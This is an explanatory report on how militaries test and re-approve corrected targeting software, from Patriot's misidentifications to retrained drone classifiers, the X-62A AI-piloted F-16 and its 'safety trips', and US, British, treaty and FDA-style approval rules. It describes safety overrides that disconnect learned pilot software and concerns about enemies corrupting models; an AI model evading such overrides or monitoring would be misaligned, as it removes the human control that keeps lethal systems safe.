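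No general-purpose update is likely to pass such a test. The updates on ImageNet changed 3% to 9% of labels from right to wrong, which would mean at least 900 negative flips in 30,000 cases. A developer could more realistically demand no *dangerous* flips, such as a civilian vehicle reclassified as a target.

The bound also applies only to cases like those in the test. If 300 of the 30,000 images show ambulances, a clean result shows only that the flip rate on ambulances is below about one in 100. If none of the images shows snow, the test supports no claim about snow.

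### Trials that are not independent

All these calculations assume that trials are independent. Littlewood and Wright thought this reasonable for a reactor, where emergencies are far apart, but it is much less reasonable for video. If 30,000 images come from 100 videos of 300 frames each, and the network is always either right or wrong for a whole video, the test contains only 100 independent trials. If none fails, the test excludes failure rates above 3%, whereas 30,000 independent trials would exclude rates above one in 10,000.

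Real frames fall in between. A rule of thumb from survey statistics is to divide the number of images by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of frames in each video and ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 30,000 images provide about as much information as 970 independent ones.

Flights past the same Patriot battery are not independent tests either. The battery that shot down the Tornado had not loaded the Mode 1 codes, so it lacked them for every aircraft that passed. A thousand flights past that battery would have been much weaker evidence than one flight past each of a thousand batteries.

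Trials can also depend on one another because the software's earlier running affects its later behaviour. The clock error at Dhahran grew with running time, so a battery that testers restarted before each trial would have passed any number of trials. To avoid such dependence when testing the software of an automatic gearbox, Söhnlein and Saglietti search its operating records for sequences of runs whose behaviour does not depend on what came before, and take a representative, independent sample from these. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to cases where assessors doubt that their tests are independent.

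### Using the same test twice

Littlewood and Wright note that a system will eventually pass a fixed test if its owner keeps trying, even if nobody repairs anything. Retraining makes it easy to try again. Suppose engineers train 20 networks that each mislabel one case in 1,000, and test each on 2,995 cases. Each network has a 5% chance of making no errors in the test. If their errors are unrelated, there is a 64% chance that at least one network will make none, and the engineers would naturally choose that one, even though it is no better than the others.

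Reusing the same test cases adds a further problem, because engineers look at which cases failed, add similar images to the training set, and test again. After several rounds they have fitted the network to the test, even though no test image entered the training data. A clean result then shows only that the network handles those 2,995 cases, which is much less than the formula implies. The safest practice is to keep a set of cases unused until the final version, test on it once, and collect a new set for the next correction. This is difficult for a weapon because realistic cases are scarce.

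Retesting on the failure that prompted the correction raises the same difficulty. Once engineers have trained the network on images of the tractor with the folded sprayer, a right answer on those images is little evidence that the correction worked, because the network may have memorised them. Holding back a few frames from the same video for testing does not help much, because they are nearly identical to the training frames.

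Engineers who patch hand-written criteria can still test the patch by replaying the Tornado's track. The replay shows whether the patch works as intended in the full system, and the engineers can read the rule to see which other tracks it covers. Engineers who retrain the network need to test it on pictures of other tractors with folded sprayers, taken in other places and on other days, that were not used in training. If only one such incident is on record, they will have to find or stage more before they can test the correction.

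## What evidence can stand in for combat?

Recordings, simulators, firing ranges, exercises and supervised use in the field can supply test cases for a corrected weapon. Each can expose faults that the others miss, but all are poor at revealing rare errors and at showing how the weapon will perform against an enemy who adapts. The results help only if somebody acts on them. Before 2003, tests had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, and exercises had shown that its identification friend or foe (IFF) worked badly, yet nobody adequately corrected either problem.

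### Recordings and simulators

The cheapest test is to replay recorded sensor data. Engineers feed old radar returns or video to the corrected software and compare its labels with what the objects really were. This shows whether the software still makes a recorded error, and it lets engineers count negative flips, which are objects the old version labeled correctly and the new version gets wrong.

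A combat recording can't show what would have followed from a different decision. If corrected Patriot software would have sent the Tornado another IFF query, the recording contains no reply, because nobody sent that query. Engineers also can't test a new way of forming tracks if the recorder saved only finished tracks and discarded the raw returns. They can check a recording by first running the old software on it. If the labels differ from those the software gave on the day, something is missing from the recording.

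In a simulation, the other aircraft can react, and engineers can create scenes too crowded or dangerous to stage in real life. DOT&E credits the Joint Simulation Environment, an F-35 fighter simulator, with making adequate testing of that aircraft possible, because it could present realistic scenarios with dense threats. But a simulator contains only what its builders put in, and the Patriot simulator left out IFF. An image-recognition network may also do well in simulation because computer graphics are cleaner than images from a real camera.

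Engineers check a simulator by comparing its predictions with real trials. Suppose it predicts that a drone's network will recognise a launcher on 90% of passes, but the network recognises it on only 14 of 20 real passes. The simulator is probably too easy, because if its prediction were right, a result that poor would occur in only about one in 90 sets of 20 passes.

Rare errors are much harder to check. Suppose the simulator predicts that the network mistakes a tractor for a launcher once in 1,000 passes, but the true rate is once in 100. Twenty real passes would have an 82% chance of showing no mistakes, so engineers would probably accept a simulator that predicts one-tenth of the true error rate.

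### Real equipment and real aircraft

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the weapon's own computer receives simulated signals. This can expose faults in timing, memory and arithmetic that don't appear on an engineer's desktop computer. A run of 100 hours against simulated Scuds would probably have revealed Patriot's clock error before Dhahran. For a small drone, the test shows whether its neural network still gives the same labels after engineers have compressed it to run on a cheap processor. But the signals usually enter behind the lens or antenna, so the test can't reveal a dirty lens or a damaged antenna. Engineers can check the simulated signals against real ones recorded from the same kind of object.

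Tests on a range use a real sensor, with real objects and weather. Engineers correcting the tractor error could fold and unfold a sprayer's boom, park the tractor at different angles, and fly the sensor past it at dawn and at noon. They would also need the enemy launcher that the tractor resembles, which is harder to get. Patriot's flight test against an anti-radiation missile was delayed by more than a decade because there was no target to test against.

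Safety limits range trials too. Testers can't safely fly a crewed aircraft past a battery armed with live missiles, so they disable the launchers before checking whether the battery would hold fire. They also choose the trial conditions and may leave out one that matters in combat. After a campaign, they can compare the trial conditions with those in which the weapon was used and add any missing ones to later trials.

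Large exercises include many friendly aircraft, several services, and radio networks that fail, all of which a test range usually lacks. The organisers know who everybody is, so they can compare every label with the true identity. But exercises can't supply a real enemy, and peacetime rules limit what anyone may transmit. Exercises are also too small to rule out rare errors. One with 500 sorties would provide less than 1% of the 61,400 failure-free flights needed to rule out Patriot's shootdown rate in 2003.

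For common faults, exercises can be a good guide, as they were with Mode 4 IFF before the Iraq war.

### Running without authority to fire

The most realistic substitute for combat is to run the corrected model on the battlefield without the ability to fire. Engineers record what it would have attacked among the enemy's real vehicles and camouflage, in real weather.

Carmakers do something similar. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, describes self-driving systems that save data mainly when the software and the driver disagree. This leaves people far less video to examine, but it misses cases where both make the same mistake, as when the crew that shot down the Tornado accepted the computer's wrong label.

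Analysts can estimate how many errors an old and a new network share by checking a random sample of the cases on which they agree. Suppose the networks examine 10,000 vehicles and disagree on 200. Analysts check all 200 disagreements and a random 200 of the 9,800 agreements. If two of the sampled agreements are wrong, the networks share an estimated 98 errors, though with so small a sample the true number could be anywhere from about a dozen to 350.

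Somebody still has to find out what each vehicle was, which may be impossible behind enemy lines. Such a trial also can't show how a crew would respond to a recommendation with real consequences, or how the enemy would change its behaviour after the first strikes. A one-way attack drone can't safely run the trial itself, but its owner could put the same network on a reconnaissance drone that comes back. The two drones would need similar cameras and flight paths.

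Patriot batteries lost the authority to fire on their own in April 2003. If the Army saved every later case in which the software labeled a friendly aircraft hostile, it would have a record of errors from real operations. That would be far better evidence about the software than the absence of further shootdowns. The Army has not said whether it kept such a record.

### Warnings before 2003

Tests and exercises before 2003 revealed the problem with identification friend or foe (IFF). The Defense Science Board wrote that it was puzzled why the problem had never attracted enough support for a lasting fix.

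Combat experience can mislead people as badly as a poor simulator. Hawley partly attributes the neglect of Patriot's misclassification errors to the Gulf War of 1991, when the system seemed to do well against Iraq's Scuds. That apparent success encouraged the air defence branch to trust Patriot to identify aircraft as well, although this is a different task from intercepting missiles. The developers showed little urgency about classification errors, the users went along with them, and soldiers continued to believe that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

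The developers looked for technical solutions, including more artificial intelligence and ways to recognise aircraft that don't answer IFF. But Hawley argues that the equipment and crew together remained too unreliable at classifying tracks. When tests exposed human errors, officials usually treated them as isolated training problems to be fixed later, and most were never fixed. The Army's test rules made this easier by counting soldiers' performance as a support issue, separate from the system's performance.

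Hawley also reviewed about 20 years of the Army's assessments of how well Patriot suited its operators. The early ones concentrated on controls, displays and questionnaires, and the methods barely changed as the software took over more of the work. The assessments never discussed whether operators could still supervise the system effectively, even as signs of trouble appeared in test results. They also didn't mention the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, although specialists had discussed the case widely.

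These warnings probably stand out more now than they did at the time. The tests must have raised many other problems that never killed anyone, and Hawley doesn't say how many. No public evidence suggests that the tests predicted the misunderstanding over launchers that led to the loss of the F-18. Still, misclassification is an obvious problem to correct in a weapon that can fire automatically. The organisation already had that test result and did not act on it, so more realistic tests would have done little to help.

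### The X-62A flights

The X-62A, the modified F-16 on which Singletary and colleagues tested their safety override, is the best-documented public example of engineers changing learned software between flights. In December 2022 it began flying with AI agents, programs trained by machine learning to pilot the aircraft. Four organisations supplied agents to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, according to its *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) tested its own agents on the same aircraft and counted 12 flights that December across both programmes. Engineers could swap agents in minutes, and AFRL's team could update an agent using flight data and fly it again within hours.

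DefenseScoop reports that DARPA's programme made 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023. That September, the X-62A flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* describes daily retraining, in which engineers updated the software overnight for a flight the next morning.

*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports a total of more than 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software, an average of about 4,800 per flight. This count doesn't show how many corrections were made, because one correction may change a single line or thousands. It may also miss retraining entirely, since retraining changes weights. No public account seems to give the number of separate changes or the checks that each had to pass.

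Shield AI, one of the companies involved, describes the general procedure in *Autonomy for the World*. An agent runs first in simulation, then on real aircraft hardware on the ground, and then in the air under supervision. Engineers fed flight data back into the simulator, but the chief test pilot, Bill Gray, told Fortune (2024) that until you fly, "it's all guesswork".

The engineers could make the updates quickly because they left the aircraft's "safety trips" unchanged, and AFRL also credits the trips for this speed. According to The Air Current, this 1990s system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. Gray said that every test therefore counted as low risk, meaning no more dangerous than normal F-16 flying, even when an unproven agent was flying.

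DARPA reported that the agents still behaved somewhat differently in the first flights than in simulation, but it found no major problems. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, however, Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, says that novel manoeuvres that had excited the developers in simulation were often what made test pilots switch the AI off. Kohler reports that no safety pilot had to switch it off during the dogfights, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other. Both accounts can be true if the updates meant to improve the agents had done so before the dogfights.

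These flights are good evidence that engineers can change a learned pilot quickly without endangering the aircraft, but they show much less about whether each change improved the pilot. Officials withheld even the win-loss ratio on national security grounds, according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024). Even if one unchanged agent had flown all 21 flights without a failure, testers could have ruled out only failure rates above about 13% at 95% confidence. The commandant of the test pilot school said there was no path to certifying an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

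The programme has since moved to more ordinary aircraft. DARPA (2026) describes an AI agent flying an F-16 with an added control kit that leaves the jet's core software unchanged. The pilot can switch between human and AI control. The closest equivalent to this protection for a targeting network is to run it without authority to fire, so that a bad update can't hurt anyone directly.

### Combat data for retraining

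Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video, gave the US military early experience updating learned models in service. The National Academies committee reports that the Air Force added Maven's models to equipment already in the field, outside its normal purchasing process. One developer built tools that cut the time to evaluate a new model from months to hours. The tools compared models on images that the models' developers had never received, which makes it harder to tailor a model to the test.

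But the committee found that such tools mostly measured the accuracy of a vision model by itself. They did not yet cover how the model affected the rest of the system, such as whether analysts could use its labels or whether other software depended on its confidence scores. An updated model could therefore pass these tests in an afternoon and still make the whole system worse.

The months saved also measure speed. To show that an update helped, a programme would have to publish the old and new error rates on the same cases, preferably with the negative flips, which are cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The committee's description of Maven's faster evaluation gives no such rates, nor do the public accounts of the X-62A flights, and Patriot's detailed test results are largely classified. The public can see that armed forces update learned systems quickly, but it has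 little evidence of how much the updates improved those systems.

Ukraine's sharing of battlefield data in 2025 and 2026 gives developers many more real cases. One company, Enabled Intelligence, intends to use 500,000 hours of drone video, which is 54 billion images at 30 frames a second. Far fewer of these will be useful examples, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

Combat footage also has gaps that more hours of it won't fill. Operators film what interests them, so the footage probably contains many tanks and comparatively few of the tractors they glanced at and ignored. Video from an attack drone ends at or before impact, often without confirming what the target was. Footage from Ukraine shows Ukrainian fields and Russian vehicles, so a network trained on it would need new tests before a war in a desert or at sea.

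Developers can make better use of such footage by splitting it by date. If they train on everything up to June and test on July, the test includes whatever the enemy changed in July. Repeating this month by month would show how fast the network goes out of date. Testing on a random tenth of all the frames and training on the rest would hide that decline, because both sets would cover the same months.

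### Updating faster than the enemy adapts

Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, argues for frequent updates in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Air Force used to upgrade its command software every couple of years, which left time for several stages of testing. Shanahan thinks AI may need updates within hours or days in a war. Without them, he says, a model will go stale or the enemy will corrupt it, and it could become worse than no AI at all. The National Academies committee agrees that deployed models are certain to meet conditions missing from their training data.

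A counterargument is that each update to a learned model weakens the evidence gathered on the previous version. Suppose a network handles 1,000 relevant cases a day without an error. If its owner updates it monthly, a month without errors can rule out an error rate above one in 10,000 for that version. If the owner updates it daily, each version's record can only rule out a rate above about one in 330. The committee expects that forward units may have to retrain models themselves when they can't reach a central facility. Several versions could then be in use at once, each with its own short record.

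The objection that an update invalidates old evidence assumes that the evidence would otherwise have stayed valid. If the enemy repaints its vehicles, earlier results are a poor guide to how the network will perform afterward, even if nobody changes the network. Whether updating is the better choice depends on how much the enemy's change reduces performance and how often updates go wrong.

In an invented example, repainting raises a network's error rate from 2% to 3%. Retraining would bring it back to 2%, but one update in five is faulty and raises it to 10%. Updating without a test gives an average error rate of 3.6%, which is worse than keeping the old network. If a quick test catches three quarters of the faulty updates, and the owner keeps the old network in those cases, the average falls to about 2.6% and updating is worthwhile. If repainting had raised the error rate to 6%, even untested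 updates would have been better on average than keeping the old network.

Fast updates therefore require fast tests. The committee supports DOT&E's recommendation that any system capable of lethal effects should pass an operational test before each substantive update enters service. It suggests that in future this could be a short test in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the system. It also wants updates tested under both old and new conditions, which would expose some of the negative flips.

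The committee expects that later versions will usually need less testing than early ones, depending on how much each update changes. That expectation fits patches better than retraining, where a small change to the data can have wide effects.

Shanahan suggests that specially qualified people in combat units could test updates during a war. They would be close to the data, but also under pressure to put the model back into use. A DOT&E official raised with the committee the idea of keeping training data in reserve, so that developers could rebuild a model if an enemy had tampered with the data or with models already in use.

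In 2023 the committee found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable way to test and maintain AI, and that DOT&E had not yet published formal guidance on testing it. Later reviews describe some of the same obstacles. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends that the Pentagon give testers and contractors shared, validated simulators and require developers by contract to disclose which parts of a system use AI. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) point out that many methods for testing machine learning don't suit military programmes, because one organisation builds the system and another tests it. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) calls for updated policies to support more modern testing of weapons in general.

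Pressure to update quickly already exists in practice. In *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt and Guertin (2025) note that the Navy has shown it can update combat software in the middle of a deployment. They also warn that DOT&E was losing many of its most experienced civilian testers and contractors. The National Academies committee had wanted the people who tested a model's original version to test its updates too.

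## Who decides that a corrected weapon may be used again?

In the United States, the armed service that owns a corrected weapon largely decides whether to use it again. The service's lawyers have to review the change. For some autonomous weapons, three senior Pentagon officials also have to approve the change if it is large enough. The main rules set no limit on how many new errors a retrained network may make. Britain has a treaty duty to review new weapons, but lawyers disagree about when retraining makes a weapon new.

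### The American directive

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that select and engage targets by themselves and weapons that automate part of that work for an operator. It divides the decisions after a correction among several people:

| Decision | Who makes it | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the change | The service that owns the weapon, with direction from DOT&E | Any change after the first operational test |
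| Testing the whole system again | DOT&E | Possibly, a change in how the system moves between operating states |
| Legal review | The service, with its lawyers | An intended modification |
| Senior approval | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | A substantial difference from what they approved before |
| Waiver of senior approval | The deputy secretary | Urgent military need |

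The tests after a change have to show that "critical safety features have not been degraded" and identify new operating states, meaning new values of the variables that describe the system's status. On Patriot, "launchers on standby" and "launchers ready, automatic mode" would be two operating states.

The directive's wording suits hand-written control software. Testing every transition might have exposed the danger in the launcher order that led to the loss of the F-18. But after its network is retrained, a drone may label thousands of vehicles differently while still moving through the same states of searching, tracking and attacking. An official could interpret "operating state" broadly enough to include the network's labels, but the directive doesn't require this.

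If engineers leave the network unchanged and add a rule that makes the drone circle for ten seconds and look again, they create a new state and new transitions. This narrower correction could then, perversely, need a larger test than retraining the network would.

The directive allows for retraining and requires testers to confirm that a weapon's algorithms can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Before a weapon that needs senior approval enters service, officials must also verify that its developers can correct unintended behaviour quickly enough. Both requirements concern speed, and whether the developer must also look for negative flips depends on whether the testers treat the classifier as a critical safety feature.

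Senior approval lapses if the weapon's algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those in the earlier approval, so that the weapon falls outside the scope of that approval. The directive doesn't define "substantially". The service that owns the weapon makes the first judgement, because it has to submit the request, and it can ask a working group of officials for advice. Officials need test results to know how much retraining has changed a network's behaviour, so testing has to come before they decide how much scrutiny the change deserves.

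Many weapons never need senior approval. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they strike equipment rather than people. Patriot in automatic mode appears to qualify, so replacing its criteria with a neural network would not by itself require approval from the three officials, though the testing rules would still apply. A drone that only homes in on a vehicle an operator has picked is also exempt, but one that searches an area for any rocket launcher is not.

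The waiver covers only the senior approval, not the testing. The Emerging Technology Observatory describes a legislative provision that requires the defence secretary to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days, with the reasons and expected duration. The provision allows a classified annex, so the public might learn very little.

The owner also has to monitor the weapon in service and notice when a change in its design or surroundings calls for more tests. Monitoring may be a weak point. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO review of ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets. Officials on three of them did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and the sample was small (ten of more than 300). But an owner who doesn't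 collect data from a deployed weapon is unlikely to notice that it needs retesting.

### Faster approvals and fewer testers

In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still dated the directive's latest update to January 2023. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new version within 90 days and annual reviews after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive had no fixed revision cycle before this. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version seems to be public.

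The memorandum also requires the government to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that the forces depend on unless officials know about the change and approve it. A manufacturer therefore shouldn't be able to retrain a targeting network and send it to deployed drones on its own authority. Officials had 120 days to draft standard test methods for AI in national security, and they may classify those methods.

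DOT&E had already issued a manual on the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, DoD Manual 5000.101, in December 2024, filling a gap the National Academies committee had noted the year before. Under the directive, DOT&E approves test plans for the largest programmes and others under its oversight, and evaluates whether weapons have met the standards, but it does not decide whether a corrected weapon goes back into use.

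In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and to stop using contractors for support. He argued that some of its work was redundant and not required by law. The services run many tests themselves, but the directive leaves several decisions about retesting to DOT&E, and frequent retraining would increase the number of those decisions. If 20 weapons each received a retrained network every month, the office would have 240 updates a year to consider in addition to its other work.

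The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which KJZZ quotes as promising an "AI-first" force, set a target of fielding the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. That target mainly concerns general-purpose models, not small networks that recognise vehicles. But the strategy also provided for a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is departmental policy, so the board could in principle waive parts of it.

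A memo on counter-drone systems bears more directly on corrected weapons. Hegseth signed it on 28 September 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Approvers must count delay as a risk, reuse other organisations' test results, and give interim or conditional approval when tests point to low or manageable risk. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* adds that services may not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use "unless a material change creates a new risk". Lawyers generally get ten days to review a weapon once they have the necessary information. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued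 a corrected copy of the memo in November.

There is a good case for treating delay as a risk, since a base that waits months for a counter-drone gun may be hit in the meantime. Reviewers can often tell from the changed line whether a threshold patch creates a new risk, but they usually can't tell this for a retrained network. A rule that permits a new review only after somebody has identified a new risk works badly when only a review would reveal that risk. Conditional approval also relies on promises of later fixes, the weakness that Hawley saw in the request to release Patriot's PDB-6 software.

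Responsibility for testing is also changing. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a plan to create a new command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. In the meantime, one task force handles operational testing, training and deployment. Combining these jobs could speed up corrections because the testers would know how units use the weapon. But it would also put the people who want the weapon returned to use close to those who judge whether it is ready. A Senate proposal would give a similar command its own authority over operational tests, though Congress may not adopt it.

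### British rules

Britain's main rules are in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. They cover an AI system's whole life, including after it enters service. Each main part of the ministry appoints a senior officer responsible for AI, and greater risks need acceptance at a higher level.

British weapon programmes also use safety cases, which are written arguments, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. If engineers retrain the system's network, the owner of the safety case has to check every part of the argument that relied on the old network, such as claims based on its measured error rate.

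This arrangement suits retraining better than a list of operating states does because, like a change-impact analysis of the evidence, it starts from the owner's claims about the weapon and traces which ones the change affects. But its quality depends on the people who write and accept the argument, and the ministry rarely publishes safety cases for weapons.

### When retraining makes a weapon new

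Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the laws of war, requires a state to review each new weapon it studies, develops, acquires or adopts. The state has to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". Britain, Russia and Ukraine are parties. The United States is not, but it reviews weapons as a matter of policy.

The reviewers consider a weapon's normal or expected use, and whether soldiers can direct it at a military target and limit its effects as the law requires. They do not require that it never err. A weapon is not automatically unlawful because its network occasionally mistakes a tractor for a launcher, but it might be if the network can't tell the two apart, at least for use in farmland, where tractors are common.

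The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, takes a broad view of when a state must review a weapon again. Its 2006 guide applies the requirement to existing weapons when a modification alters their function, and to weapons modified after passing a review. Directive 3000.09 also requires legal review of an intended "modification", and that clause does not limit the requirement to substantial modifications. Neither text specifies how thorough the review of a small change should be.

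The lawyers Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders favour legal reviews that begin during design and continue throughout a weapon's service. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) also proposes life-cycle oversight as one remedy. Under this approach, the legal reviewer would see each important retraining, rather than approving the weapon once and reviewing it again only if somebody declared it new.

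It is harder to decide when to review a weapon that keeps learning after deployment, because no engineer decides on each update. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* argues that developers can test a fixed network before use, but that certification of an adaptive one may become less certain as the weapon meets new conditions. Since 2021 the ICRC has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Such a ban could rule out some adaptive weapons. Most targeting networks are frozen between updates, so for them the dispute is about which updates to review.

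Much of this disagreement is about what the lawyers approved. If they approved one set of weights, every retraining creates a new weapon, and a network updated weekly needs 52 full reviews a year. If they approved a function, such as attacking launchers in open country with error rates below stated limits, a retrained network that stays within the limits is the same weapon. The second reading is more practical, but it gives real protection only if the review states limits that testers can measure. Article 36 does not require states to publish their reviews, so outsiders can't tell whether Russia reviewed the V2U or reviews it again after updates.

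### Agreeing on changes in advance

Medical regulators have faced the same difficulty. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires the maker of a cleared device to apply again if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. When a maker regularly retrains its software, this can lead to repeated arguments about which changes are significant. The FDA therefore accepts a predetermined change control plan, which it reviews with the device. Congress gave it explicit authority for these plans in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices two years later.

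The plan has three parts. The maker lists the changes it intends to make, such as retraining on images from more hospitals. It sets out how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each version, including the results a version has to achieve. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will control the risks. The plan lets the maker release a later version without a new application, but only if that version follows the plan and achieves the required results. An early example was Caption Guidance, software that the FDA authorised in 2020 to help medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart.

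A similar plan for a drone might let engineers add training images to existing classes without a new approval, but require one if they add a type of target, change the camera or lower the confidence threshold. Testers who do not work for the developer would hold the test images. The plan would set separate limits for missed launchers and for civilian vehicles labelled as targets, and require enough test cases to support those limits statistically. Each version should also be compared with the one that officials originally approved, because small losses can accumulate. If ten successive updates each lose 1% of the remaining launchers, together they lose almost 10%, although each update might look acceptable.

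The main advantage is that officials set the limits before anyone knows the results. After a failed test during a war, they would face strong pressure to decide that the new errors were tolerable.

Other parts of the medical system are harder to apply to weapons. A hospital can often check a diagnosis later against a biopsy, but the owner of an attack drone may never find out what it hit. Air defence is a partial exception, because an air force knows where its own aircraft flew and could check how the system labelled each one. The FDA neither makes nor uses the devices it reviews, while the Pentagon approves weapons that it also buys and operates.

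Secrecy makes outside checking even harder. The FDA can publish a summary of an approved plan, but the enemy could learn from a drone's public plan which vehicles its network confuses. Inspectors with security clearance could read the plan instead, if the government gave them enough staff and independence. The enemy can also change its vehicles to defeat the network, so a weapon's plan would need to expire when conditions no longer match those in its tests.

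### One correction under these rules

Suppose an American drone without a radio link searches a kill box for rocket launchers and destroys a tractor with a folded sprayer. The drone is an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09 because an operator chose a type of target rather than a particular vehicle. Senior officials approved the drone before it entered service. Engineers now add pictures of similar tractors to the existing class "civilian vehicle" and retrain the drone's neural network.

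They test both versions on 30,000 images that neither network has seen. The old network mislabels 1,500 and the new one 1,200. The new one corrects 900 errors and makes 600 negative flips. It no longer mistakes 40 civilian vehicles for launchers, including all the tractors with folded sprayers, but it makes that mistake with 12 others, four of them ambulances.

The directive requires the service to test whether critical safety features have become worse. The kill box works as before, and there are no new operating states. The network now labels 28 fewer civilian vehicles as launchers overall, which supports releasing the update, but the four ambulances are a reason to hold it back. The directive doesn't settle the matter. The service could reasonably argue that the algorithm does not "substantially differ", since the targets, mission and environment are unchanged. If the three officials accept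 that argument, they don't have to approve the weapon again.

The lawyers still have to review the modification, and in Britain the owner would also have to revise the safety case. Ambulances have special protection under the laws of war, so a careful reviewer would want to know whether four errors on ambulances are a coincidence or a pattern. But if nobody has counted the flips and the lawyers see only that total errors fell from 1,500 to 1,200, they have no reason to ask about ambulances.

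A predetermined plan that allowed no new misidentification of civilian vehicles as launchers would block this version at once. The engineers would have to retrain the model again and test it on new images. In the meantime, the owner could keep the drones grounded or use them only where there are no farms.

Suppose the engineers leave the network unchanged and patch a hand-written limit instead. The drone already ignores any launcher label on a vehicle less than 6 metres long, and they raise the limit to 7 metres. The same clauses of the directive apply, including the requirements for testing and legal review. A new senior approval would be very unlikely, because the change is obviously small. As with the speed threshold, reviewers can count the recorded cases that the patch affects, although errors in the drone's length estimates make the cutoff imprecise.

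Another Pentagon rule does treat some patches differently. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, an instruction that took effect in September 2026 requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. If a coding assistant wrote the new length limit, an engineer would have to check it before release.
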